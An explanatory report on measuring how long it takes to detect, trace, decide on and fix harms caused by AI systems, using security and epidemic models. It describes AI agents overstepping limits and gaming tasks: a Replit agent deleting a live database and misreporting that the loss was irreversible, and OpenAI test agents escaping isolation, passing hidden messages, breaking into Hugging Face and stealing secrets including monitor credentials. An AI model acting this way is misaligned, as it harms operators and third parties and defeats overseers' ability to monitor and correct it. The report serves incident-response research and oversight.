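# How long it takes to detect, trace, decide on and fix an AI harm

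## The four stages of responding to an AI harm

When an AI system starts to do damage, people have to notice that something is wrong, find out which system is responsible, decide what to do and then do it. The damage usually keeps growing while they work. The time this takes varies. According to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it had begun to produce toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made up facts, after three days. Few outside products depended on either system, so withdrawing them was comparatively easy.

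Dividing a total response time, such as 16 hours, into stages shows where the time went and which part of it a better-prepared company could have saved. Whether the total was short enough depends on the response window, which is the time between the start of the harm and the point at which it exceeds what people can tolerate or undo.

### What starts and stops each clock

| Stage | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
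|---|---|---|
| Detection time | the harmful activity begins (the onset) | a person or monitor able to raise the matter recognises that something is wrong |
| Attribution time | that recognition occurs | someone knows which model, deployment or account is responsible |
| Decision time | the people in charge have enough information to act | they give the order to act |
| Remediation time | they give that order | the harm has stopped growing and someone has confirmed the fix |

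A deployment here means one product or service that runs on a model. Thousands of deployments may use the same model, so identifying the model may not be enough to know which deployment to switch off.

Investigators usually establish the onset afterwards, from logs, so the response team cannot know its own detection time during the incident. The start of decision time is the least precise entry in the table, because "enough information" is a judgement, and two honest people can place it hours apart. It helps to record who knew what and when, and to decide later where the boundary falls.

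Some definitions of response leave out the time it takes to detect a harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, defines incident response in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) as containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident once someone has identified it. A company that measured its response time on that definition could report an hour for a harm that had gone on for a month.

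Remediation can involve both containment and a fix. Containment is a quick measure that stops or slows the harm before anyone has fixed its cause, such as revoking an account's access or switching off one feature. A fix addresses the cause, for example by retraining the model so that it no longer misbehaves. Containment often has a time limit. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current incident guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives as examples an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours and a temporary one that they must remove within two weeks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) points out that lifting containment before the threat is gone puts everyone back where they were before containment. A useful timeline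 therefore records both the hour at which the harm stopped growing and the hour at which somebody confirmed the fix.

### Serial and parallel paths

Each stage in the table sometimes waits for the one above it, but not always. The numbers in the sketch below are hours since onset, invented for illustration.

```
Serial path
  0 onset > 6 detected > 16 traced > 20 order to act > 32 fixed

Parallel path
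  0 onset > 6 detected > 7 order to contain > 8 contained
            6 detected > 16 traced > 20 order to fix > 32 fixed
```

Both teams confirm their fix at hour 32. On the serial path the harm may grow for all 32 hours, and on the parallel path it grows for eight. The second team traces and repairs the problem no faster than the first. It prevents 24 hours of possible growth by giving one order early, on less information, and by having something to switch off.

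A victim can often detect and respond to an attack without knowing which model is attacking. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the model-hosting platform Hugging Face reported that it had detected and responded to a break-in by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI's own statement on the incident came five days later, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

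Repair can also start before anyone knows the cause. A provider that suspects its latest update can go back to an earlier version known to be safe and look for the fault afterwards. If the second team had done so at hour 8 and needed the same 12 hours for the work, it would have finished at hour 20, only four hours after the tracing ended. Adding up the four durations would then overstate the total, because some of the stages would have overlapped. The elapsed time is the length of the longest chain of steps that had to happen one after another.

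Stages can also restart. For example, a team might blame a faulty update and reverse it, only to see the harmful outputs continue because the true cause was a stolen account. The team thought it had finished attribution, but that stage lasts until someone knows which model, deployment or account is responsible, so the hours spent reversing the update count as attribution. A timeline that records them as remediation will make the company look slow at fixing the problem when it was slow at diagnosing it.

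A diagnosis may be correct but too narrow. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's magnitude one of the hardest parts of a response, and warn that a superficial search can let the incident continue indefinitely on targets nobody checked. The recorded end of the incident will then stay wrong until someone discovers that it continued.

### Misuse, malfunction and agentic harm

How long each stage takes depends a good deal on what kind of harm it is, because different people see it first.

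Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with an AI system, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write phishing emails. The chatbot's provider is in the best position to notice, because the requests pass through its servers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers run automated filters on inputs and outputs, and later run slower checks on stored conversations. The person who receives the email is less likely to notice, because it may contain nothing that shows a model wrote it, or which one.

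Malfunction is harm from a system that behaves wrongly in ordinary use, without anyone intending it. For example, an airline's assistant might tell passengers about a refund they cannot get. Users tend to notice these harms first and complain individually. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were production faults in services that engineers watch closely, so the share could well be higher for subtler harms. When a harm is thinly spread, no single user may see enough to recognize a pattern, and the press may be the first to connect the complaints. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds its cases by following news reports.

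Agentic harm comes from actions that an AI system takes on its own through tools, accounts or networks. In a minor case, a coding agent might copy a confidential file into an unprotected folder while doing an unrelated job. Whoever runs the agent should notice first, if they log its actions and a person or program reads the log. If the agent has accessed another organisation's systems, that organisation may notice first.

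These are only tendencies. The classes also look alike from outside. When an agent breaks into a company, the break-in is misuse if a user told the agent to do it and agentic harm if the agent acted unasked, but the company's security staff see the same intrusion either way. The class often becomes clear only at the end of attribution, so a response plan that starts by establishing whether the harm is misuse puts a slow step before a fast one.

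### Time-based security

The idea of judging a defence by comparing clocks is older than the present AI systems. The security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, gave it a journal-length treatment, and in a later article for Cyber Defense Magazine Schwartau put the rule in one line:

P > D + R

P is how long a protection withstands an attacker, D is how long it takes to detect the attack, and R is how long it takes to react. A safe that resists a torch for an hour is good enough if the alarm and the police together take ten minutes.

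Schwartau argues that nobody can measure P, the protection time, for a computer network, because new flaws turn up daily and administrators misconfigure things. He therefore sets P to zero. The exposure time is then E = D + R, the detection time plus the reaction time, during which the attacker can act freely. His example is a jeweller's window that takes no time to break. The alarm goes off within a second. Dialling the police takes 20 seconds, their check of the call another 20, and sending a car 20 more. The drive takes between one and four minutes, so the total exposure is between 121 and 301 seconds.

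For a company network, he supposes that a detector needs 10 seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, that person needs five minutes to reach a keyboard, and the fix takes two more, for a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He adds that notification can sometimes take 64 hours, the length of time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. In that case the other steps add little to the total, and a faster detector would save at most 10 seconds.

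Schwartau's D is the detection time used here, and his R combines the time for tracing, deciding and fixing. He hardly needs a separate term for tracing in an ordinary network attack, since an administrator can block an address without knowing who is behind it. With AI, the organisation that suffers the harm often can't switch the model off itself and has to find out who can. Deciding should also be timed separately, because the analyst who understands the problem may have no authority to shut down a product with millions of users.

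The response window takes the place of P. P describes the strength of a lock, while the response window depends on how fast the harm grows and how much of it people will accept, so it exists even when every safeguard has already failed. Like the original rule, this version assumes that detection works, so it can't be applied to a harm that nobody ever notices, which has no D.

### The incident-response cycle, and what AI does to it

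The other ancestor is the incident-response cycle of computer security. NIST's 2012 guide presented it as a loop of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues write that organisations then usually finished responding and recovering within a day or two, but that recovery now often takes weeks or months. They have replaced the loop with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are continuous. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response, and recovery may begin while the response is still going on.

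This scheme puts both attribution and decision under Respond. The guide covers them, and calls setting priorities perhaps the most critical decision point in the process. But timing only the six functions gives one figure for three different delays. Some of the delay may be deliberate. Nelson and colleagues mention teams that divert an attacker into a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the environment, to gather evidence, and they warn that the attacker may use the extra time to get further in.

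Most writing on AI incidents modifies the NIST cycle. O'Brien and colleagues adapted the 2012 version for AI developers. Gruetzemacher, who deals with catastrophic cases in which AI systems escape human control, adds a verification step between detection and response, and divides response into containment and "threat neutralization". To shorten the decision in accidents, such as automated systems driving one another into a spiral, he proposes circuit-breakers that trip automatically, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, so that people make the decision in advance. For systems that actively resist, he recommends deliberate, graduated escalation, which is bound to be slower. He leaves detection and verification out of scope, and concedes that some losses of control could move faster than people can decide.

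In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), the agent handles the whole cycle itself. After each tool use, the software has the agent check the result against written rules, for example to see whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If a rule applies, the agent undoes the damage, abandons its task and writes a new rule to block the same plan next time. In tests on coding agents, computer-use agents and agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, detection, remediation and prevention of repeats each succeeded more than 90% of the time. That would cut the response to a few steps by the agent, with no need for attribution. But developers have to anticipate the incident, or use a model to do so, and the agent judges its own conduct. The method suits honest mistakes, and the results don't show whether it works on an agent that conceals what it is doing.

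*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, divides the work by role. In it, organisations that deploy AI disable affected applications, providers revoke access or restore an earlier model, and attacked organisations need guidance on detection and attribution. The four stages of responding to a single incident may therefore be split among three different organisations. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, finds that existing research offers fragmented measures, many of them borrowed from conventional security operations, when a response has to treat prompts, tool permissions and the model itself as things that can go wrong.

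Researchers also haven't settled when an AI incident begins and ends. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with whether repeated failures count as one incident or several. Anyone timing a response has to pick a rule, and the choice can change the measured time from days to months. The rule used here follows from the table. If the harm returns before anyone has confirmed a fix, timing continues from the original onset, but if the same failure returns after a fix that held, timing starts again from a new onset.

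## Estimating how fast the harm grows and how much time that leaves

An estimate of the response window should start with how the harm grows, because a three-day response can be useless against one harm and more than adequate against another. Four growth patterns are enough for a first estimate. In the table, D is the total delay from onset to fix, M is the tolerated harm, h is the harm done per hour, H0 is the harm at onset, and T is the doubling time.

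| Growth pattern | Example | Harm after delay D | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One irreversible act | An agent deletes the only copy of a database | The whole loss, whatever D is | None |
| Steady harm | A service outage | h × D | M / h |
| Doubling harm | COVID-19 in Europe in early 2020 | H0 × 2^(D/T) | T × log2(M / H0) |
| Harm that levels off | Influenza in a boarding school | Doubles at first, then flattens near the number exposed | Longer than for doubling, and unlimited if M covers everyone exposed |

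### A real case of each pattern

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software from a user's instructions. The agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the system. This wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable (SFist, 2025).

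The deletion was reversible, although people often cite the case as an example of irreversible damage and the agent told Lemkin that he could not undo it. Vanlightly, a software blogger, relates that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that reversed database changes. The deletion took a moment, but the loss lasted until the rollback, and any hours that Lemkin spent believing the agent made it longer. Whether an act is irreversible depends on what copies exist, so it is worth checking for them before giving up.

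If there had been no copy, the company would have lost the data even if all four stages had taken no time. A quick response would only have prevented a second deletion. For this pattern of harm, money has to go into preventing the act or making it reversible. Masad announced one measure of each kind. Replit would separate development databases from production databases and improve its rollback.

An outage is the simplest case of steady harm. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives a second-hand account of a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug instead deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The account does not include an hourly cost. If about the same number of customers were without the service throughout, restoring it in six and a half hours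 would have halved the harm.

Harm doubles at regular intervals when each instance produces more, as infections do. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments intervened, with doubling times ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days across countries. An AI harm could grow this way if, say, an agent used each account it took over to take over others.

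Doubling cannot go on forever, because the people or machines left to harm run out. *The challenges of modeling and forecasting the spread of COVID-19* (2020) derives exponential growth from the standard epidemic model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, but the derivation works only while almost everyone is still susceptible. A closed community runs out of susceptible people soonest. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) uses data from a 1978 influenza outbreak in one such community, a boys' boarding school, to set an upper bound on its estimate of how contagious influenza is. The evidence for the levelling off is therefore the model, not a measured curve. A fraud bot working through a stolen list of customers would reach a similar limit at the end of the list.

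### The arithmetic of doubling

The doubling pattern needs the most care because people tend to misjudge it. Suppose the harm at the onset is H0, counted in whatever unit matters, such as accounts taken over. After one doubling time it is 2 × H0, after two it is 4 × H0, and a delay of D contains D/T doublings. So:

```
harm after delay D = H0 × 2^(D/T)
```

Setting the harm equal to M, the tolerated harm, and solving for the delay gives the time allowed:

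```
time allowed = T × log2(M / H0)
```

The logarithm is the number of times the harm can double before it passes the limit. In a hypothetical case, a harm that starts with one case and becomes intolerable at 1,024 can double ten times. Responders would have 30 days if it doubled every three days, but only 60 hours if it doubled every six hours.

The time allowed is proportional to T but depends only weakly on M. A company that decides it can tolerate twice as much harm gains only one doubling time. Pellis and colleagues point out that, with cases doubling every three days, the extreme effort of doubling hospital capacity would have gained only three days.

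If the four stages run one after another, the total delay D is their sum, and an hour saved at any stage divides the final harm by the same amount, 2^(1/T), where T is the doubling time in hours. Saving an hour cuts the final harm by 11% when T is six hours and by 1% when T is three days. It therefore makes sense to shorten whichever stage is easiest to shorten. This holds only if the doubling time stays constant and the fix stops the growth completely, but some fixes only reduce the harm. If stages overlap, saving an hour helps only when it shortens the longest chain of steps.

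### When people notice the harm at a fixed size

People often notice a harm only once it reaches some size S, when somebody sees a pattern in the complaints or a count passes an alarm level. The detection time is then T × log2(S / H0). Faster growth shortens this time but doesn't change the harm at detection, which is S.

The later stages don't get shorter in the same way. People need a certain time to trace the harm, decide and carry out a fix, and that time has no reason to shrink because the harm is doubling faster. If the three later stages take R in total, the harm at the end is:

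```
final harm = S × 2^(R/T)
```

How fast the harm grows affects only how much harm occurs after detection. In the invented figures below, the harm starts with one case, someone notices it at 64 cases, and tracing it, deciding what to do and fixing it together take three days.

| | Doubles every 3 days | Doubles every 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | 18 days | 1.5 days |
| Harm at detection | 64 | 64 |
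| Doublings during the later stages | 1 | 12 |
| Harm at the end | 128 | 262,144 |
| Total time from onset to fix | 21 days | 4.5 days |

The faster incident did 2,048 times as much harm as the slower one, although the company detected it in a twelfth of the time and completed the whole response in less than a quarter of the time. The monitoring and staff were the same for both. A manager who compared only the times would think the company had handled the faster incident much better. Average detection time can therefore fall because harms are growing faster, even if monitoring has not improved.

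If the tolerated harm is 1,024, the harm can double four times after it is detected at 64. For the slow harm, that takes 12 days, and the response takes three. The fast harm reaches the limit in 60 hours. Detection takes 36 of them, which leaves 24 hours for a response that takes 72.

Better monitoring alone could not keep the fast incident under the limit. Even if a monitor caught the first case, three days of growth would turn it into 4,096, four times the limit. Noticing at 8 cases instead of 64 would gain three doublings, or 18 hours, and leave 42 hours for the later stages. The company also has to shorten tracing, deciding and fixing, or contain the harm before it has finished tracing it. Within one incident, an hour saved is still worth the same in any stage, but the fast incident has fewer detection hours left to save than a slower one.

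### When growth is not exponential

The result also holds for steady harm, but it is much weaker. Suppose one harm adds 1 case a day and another adds 12, the same ratio of speeds as before, and someone notices each at 64 cases. After three more days, the first has reached 67 cases and the second 100. The faster harm still adds more cases in that time, but only in proportion to its speed.

When the exposed population is limited, the formula overstates the final harm. If only 100,000 accounts were exposed in the fast illustration, the usual S-shaped curve for a spreading harm would give about 72,000 cases after four and a half days, not 262,144. But the time allowed hardly changes. Reaching 1,024 cases would still take just over 60 hours, because 99% of the accounts would remain unharmed and growth would have barely slowed. With only 2,000 accounts exposed, it would take about 66 hours. Levelling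 off gives a responder little extra time unless the tolerated harm is a large share of everyone exposed.

A doubling time estimated in the first hours of an incident may also be too short, because growth can slow after the start. *The challenges of modeling and forecasting the spread of COVID-19* notes that infections double faster in the first days, before any early patients have recovered, than they do afterwards. Underestimating the doubling time makes people hurry, which usually does less harm than delay.

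### When detection depends on luck

Some harms can be detected without a build-up of complaints, by one alert customer or from one log that a reviewer happens to open. The timing is then a matter of chance. *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory* (2008) models detection this way, giving every infectious person the same chance of detection per unit of time, to study how many people are infectious when the first case is detected.

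A simplified version, with smooth doubling in place of random spread, shows how this changes the result. Let δ be the chance per hour that any one active case raises the alarm. The first alarm then comes, on average, after the cases have been active for 1/δ hours between them. Adding up those hours over a doubling curve gives:

```
average harm at first alarm = H0 + ln(2) / (δ × T)
```

Here ln(2) is about 0.69. T is in the denominator, so a faster harm is larger when the alarm comes, because each existing case has had less time to set it off. If δ is such that the slow harm averages 64 cases at the first alarm, the fast one averages 757, and three more days take it to about 3.1 million. So if detection depends on chance in this way, the fixed-size calculation underestimates how large fast harms get. The size at the first alarm also varies widely, and in one incident in ten it will be more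 than about 2.3 times the average.

Growth speed again has no effect on the average number of victims at the first report if the chance of a report depends on each new victim and not on each hour. If each victim has a 1 in 64 chance of reporting the harm immediately, the first report comes on average with the 64th victim, however fast the victims accumulate. Anyone applying the fixed-size result to a particular harm therefore needs to know what triggers detection.

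Other arrangements fall between these. *The nexus between disease surveillance, adaptive human behavior and epidemic containment* (2025) models a health service that tests a set number of randomly chosen people each day, and counts an outbreak as detected once the chance of having found at least one case reaches 95%. How far the disease has spread by then depends on how many people the service tests. Likewise, if a provider's staff read a fixed sample of conversations each day, the size of that sample partly determines how large a harm will be when they notice it.

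Scheduled checks add a delay that doesn't depend on the size of the harm. *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2026) combines ordinary diagnosis with mass screening on set dates, so a person infected after one screening can be found only through diagnosis until the next. Similarly, if a company reviews its logs every 24 hours, a harm that starts minutes after a review can go unnoticed for a day. In that day, a harm that doubles every three days grows by about a quarter, and one that doubles every six hours grows sixteenfold.

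Checks can also miss recent cases. An earlier version of Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues' 2021 paper, *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, explains that one round of mass testing finds a smaller share of infected people when an epidemic grows quickly, because many of them caught the virus within the previous two days and would not yet test positive. A count of fraud complaints would likewise miss victims who have not opened their bank statements.

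### When nobody knows the doubling time

At the start of an incident, T is usually a guess, and it can be badly wrong even when many experts are working on it. Pellis and colleagues report that doubling-time estimates of five to seven days, mostly from early Chinese data, dominated the published work on COVID-19 while European cases were doubling every three days. The UK government's scientific advisers revised their estimate of five to six days after a meeting on 20 March 2020, at which two separate analyses gave three days.

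The time allowed is proportional to T, so if T is half what people believed, they have half the time. The effect on the harm is much larger. Cases typically went on growing for at least nine days after a government introduced a measure, because new infections took that long to show up as cases. Someone who believed cases were doubling every six days would have expected them to rise 2.8 times during that wait, but they rose about eightfold.

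A first estimate of the doubling time, T, is the time between two counts of the harm divided by the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. For example, if a provider has found 20 hijacked accounts by 9 a.m. on Monday and 90 by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the ratio is 4.5 and its logarithm is 2.17, so T is 24 / 2.17, or about 11 hours.

A change in how hard people look for cases distorts the estimate. Missing a constant share of cases does not, Pellis and colleagues point out, because it lowers every count by the same factor. If the provider added analysts overnight, and Monday's staff would have found only 45 accounts by Tuesday, the true doubling time is nearer 20 hours. If overworked analysts fall behind, the harm will seem to grow more slowly than it does. Pellis and colleagues therefore compared confirmed cases across countries with Italian hospital and intensive-care admissions, which depend less on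 testing. For an AI harm, the provider could similarly check its own flags against refund claims or bank reports.

If counts are missing but people understand how the harm spreads, they can use a formula from Fraser and colleagues, which puts the doubling time at roughly:

```
ln(2) × Tg / (R0 − 1)
```

R0 is the average number of people whom one infected person infects in a population where everyone is susceptible, and Tg is the average time between one infection and the next. If each hijacked account led to two more after an average of eight hours, T would be about five and a half hours. Fraser and colleagues offer the formula only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Responders need both R0 and Tg to estimate how much time they have. Pellis and colleagues show that an R0 of 2.2 fits both an epidemic that doubles every 7.4 days and one that doubles in less than half that time.

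A responder who can only narrow T to a range should calculate with the short end. In the illustration above, a T of between 6 and 12 hours leaves between 24 and 48 hours after detection, so a plan that needs 40 hours may take too long. Waiting to see whether a first measure works uses up some of that time. On 23 March 2020 Pellis and colleagues told the UK government's modelling group that hospitals would probably exceed their limits even if the government acted at once. They argued that the government had to decide on further measures before it could see the effect of closing pubs and restaurants, which it had done three days earlier. The first national lockdown came into force the next day.

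### How epidemic models split the delay

Epidemiologists divided response delays into stages, and calculated the effect of each, well before anyone did so for AI harms. Fraser and colleagues start from an ideal response in which health workers isolate people as soon as symptoms appear. Even then, isolation alone contains an outbreak only if each patient infects, on average, fewer than one other person before showing symptoms. SARS met this condition. They put its R0 in Hong Kong at between 2 and 4, with less than 11% of transmission occurring before symptoms, so each patient infected fewer than 0.5 people on average at that stage. For pandemic influenza they put the share before symptoms at between 30% and 50%, so even at the low end of that range, isolation alone fails once R0 exceeds about 3.3. Any delay in isolating patients raises the share of transmission that isolation comes too late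 to prevent. A harm that spreads mostly before anyone could recognise it has the same kind of limit, which faster decisions won't remove.

*Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19* (Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues, 2020) is the closest match to the four stages. It models a testing delay, which runs from a person's first symptoms to a positive test and isolation, and a separate tracing delay, which runs from that test until health workers have found and quarantined the person's contacts. The simulation assumes that tracers find 80% of infected contacts, and estimates the share of each patient's onward transmissions that the response prevents.

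| | Contacts traced at once | Contacts traced after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at once | 79.9% | 62.4% |
| Tested after 3 days | 41.8% | 21.0% |

In this model, a delay in testing does more harm than an equal delay in tracing. A three-day delay in testing reduces the share of transmission prevented by 38 percentage points, compared with about 17 for a three-day delay in tracing. A late test does more harm because it postpones both the patient's isolation and the start of tracing, while late tracing doesn't affect the patient's isolation. Isolating the patient immediately, without any tracing, prevents 50.4% of transmission. If testing is delayed by three days or more, even perfect tracing can't bring the average number of people each patient infects below one, which is necessary for the epidemic to shrink.

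The equal-value rule therefore fails whenever a stage triggers some protective action. If a company suspends a suspicious account on detection and traces the cause afterwards, an hour lost before the suspension allows more harm than an hour lost after it. The model also describes a harm that can't be stopped in one step, since each infected person needs a separate response. It fits hijacked accounts that must each be reset, but the simple formula is a better guide for a faulty AI model that a provider can withdraw in one step.

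Other models also show that delay matters, but they differ on how much delay a response can tolerate. In *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, contacts keep infecting people during the tracing delay unless someone detects them first. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*, a systematic review, found that cutting the tracing delay from three days to zero helps substantially, and that tracing with a delay of up to three days may still work. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates a government that adjusts its restrictions to the latest case counts. When the counts were two days old instead of 14, total cases were 80% lower, and the government needed slightly lighter restrictions on average.

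Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, another systematic review, covers 18 modelling studies and 14 observational ones. In the models, prompt and thorough tracing could stop the epidemic, while slower tracing could only slow it. The observational studies also linked tracing with better control, but the reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. The models are good evidence for how delays combine, but much weaker evidence for how many cases a particular health service would have prevented.

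It is hard to estimate how fast a harm grows partly because responders seldom record its size at each step. *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states* divides the delay into four parts that end with the first patient seeking care, the investigation, the response and the confirmation of the outbreak. Outbreak reports rarely gave the number of cases at detection or response, so the researchers estimated it by simulating 10,000 outbreaks. Readers of an AI incident report that gives the hour of each step but not the size of the harm would also have to estimate it.

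### No common measure of attack and defence speed

To apply the formulas to a cyberattack by AI agents, a responder needs the speeds of the attack and the defence in comparable units. In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of research on agents that can carry out attacks, Siddik (2026) concludes that no common measure of the two speeds is available and that nobody yet knows how to measure the gap between them in a controlled setting. The review is a single-author preprint, and Siddik does not claim that it is exhaustive.

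The published figures come in different units. Hugging Face counted many thousands of actions by the agents that broke into its systems in July 2026, but that count measures the volume of activity, not how fast the damage grew. On the defending side, Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) report in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* that their system analyses a malware incident in one to two minutes, but they give no comparable speed for the malware.

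One possible measure, based on the formula for the final harm, is R divided by T, the number of times the harm doubles between detection and fix. It is 1 in the slow illustration and 12 in the fast one, and it would make incidents of very different speeds comparable. Calculating it for a real attack would require two counts of the damage, the time of each count, and the times of detection and fix, all from the same incident.

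## Reconstructing a timeline: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production servers without being told to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it used only internally. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. It relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet.

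OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (technical report, 26 August 2026). Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in the package store, an internal service that supplied their software. From there they reached the internet, and then Hugging Face.

In this case of agentic harm, one company ran the agents and another suffered the damage. Few cases are as well documented. OpenAI's report ends with a table that times events to the minute, Hugging Face published two accounts of its own, and three outside researchers read part of the record. Even so, the response time can come out as hours or as months, depending on choices made in calculating it.

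### The dated record

The table below separates what the agents did (middle column) from what people did (right-hand column). The onset of the harm has to be dated from the agents' actions, and detection, decision and repair from people's actions. Times are in UTC, and the rows follow OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April, 07:59 | Wrote a first stray file to the package store | |
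| 12 May, 17:06 | Posted the first message for other agents | |
| 13 May | Used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file | |
| 26 May, 18:24 | Reached the internet through the store | Around this date, an internal team saw the messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Took administrator control of the store | |
| 27 June | | Staff investigated an alert and traced it to the test; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
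| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders opened an incident and took the store offline |
| 6–7 July | | OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online (6 July, 01:16) and resumed the tests (7 July) |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained the first data from a Hugging Face server | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran the first command on a Hugging Face server | |
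| 13 July | Ended their activity in Hugging Face's systems | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Staff began stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the research model's family |

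OpenAI gives the times of the agents' acts to the minute, but only dates for the May sighting and the June alert. Those two events appear in the narrative of its report but not in the table at the end. A timeline copied from that table would put the first sign that anyone had noticed on 5 July, 40 days after the internal team's May sighting.

Adding the day of the week also helps. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday, and the agents got their first data from Hugging Face on a Saturday. OpenAI does not say whether weekend staffing slowed its response, and three alerts are too few to show that it did. But after the attack, Hugging Face announced that it had improved its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

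### Eight days, then five and a half hours

The simplest calculation starts with the first data from Hugging Face and runs to the moment when OpenAI's staff began to stop the agents.

```
11 July 04:38  first data from a Hugging Face server
                   8 days 7 hours 25 minutes
19 July 12:03  alert at OpenAI
                   5 hours 34 minutes
19 July 17:37  staff begin stopping the test runs
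```

The agents kept working during those five and a half hours. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, the keys and passwords that OpenAI's systems use to identify themselves to one another. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine that the package store ran on, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. By 17:00 agents had taken over connection points that other agents were using for the test. At 17:34, three minutes before staff began to stop the runs, an agent solved the task that OpenAI had set.

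OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the 19 July alert had counted as severe, that rule would have stopped the runs about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

Stopping the runs did not remove what the agents had left behind. The administrator account from 16:48 remained until 00:55 the next morning, just over eight hours. In the first hours of 20 July, responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and they disabled 311 storage areas that the models had used for messages.

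The interval of 5 hours 34 minutes covers both attribution and decision, and the published record does not show how long each took. OpenAI writes that staff later connected the alert with ExploitGym, but does not say when. The order to stop must have come before 17:37, when staff began carrying it out.

### An alert about a different harm

The 8 days and 7 hours run from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to the alert of 19 July, which concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own network. Some of the same testing had caused both, but the break-in at Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert, and OpenAI did not connect the two until the day after it. The interval is therefore not the time OpenAI took to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

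An alert on 14 July would have come too late to protect Hugging Face's servers, but it could have prevented the thefts inside OpenAI on the 19th. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIはなぜHugging Faceを侵害したのか、詳細な調査結果を公表* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's account, agents regained access to OpenAI's internal network between 13 and 19 July and took administrator control of a research cluster. The harm inside OpenAI was still growing when the alert went off.

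OpenAI had to act much earlier to protect Hugging Face. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server 11 hours and 29 minutes after they first obtained data. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. If Hugging Face could have tolerated losing some configuration data but not control of its machines, the response window was about eleven and a half hours.

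OpenAI's staff worked fast enough on 19 July to have met that deadline with an earlier alert. If the alert had sounded when the first data was stolen, at 04:38 on 11 July, and tracing and deciding had again taken 5 hours and 34 minutes, they would have begun stopping the runs at 10:12, almost six hours before the first command. So for this harm, measured from this onset, slow detection was enough to make the response fail. OpenAI claims its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

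The record has less detail on how fast the damage grew. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, the first at 16:07 on 11 July, but does not say when the count reached 41. If it did so by the end of 13 July, the count doubled every ten and a half hours or faster, on average. Servers are also a poor measure of the damage, since a single one may hold the credentials for a whole cluster.

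### Whether 27 June counts as detection

Someone able to raise the problem had arguably recognised it on 27 June, although everything above assumes that OpenAI detected it on 19 July. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

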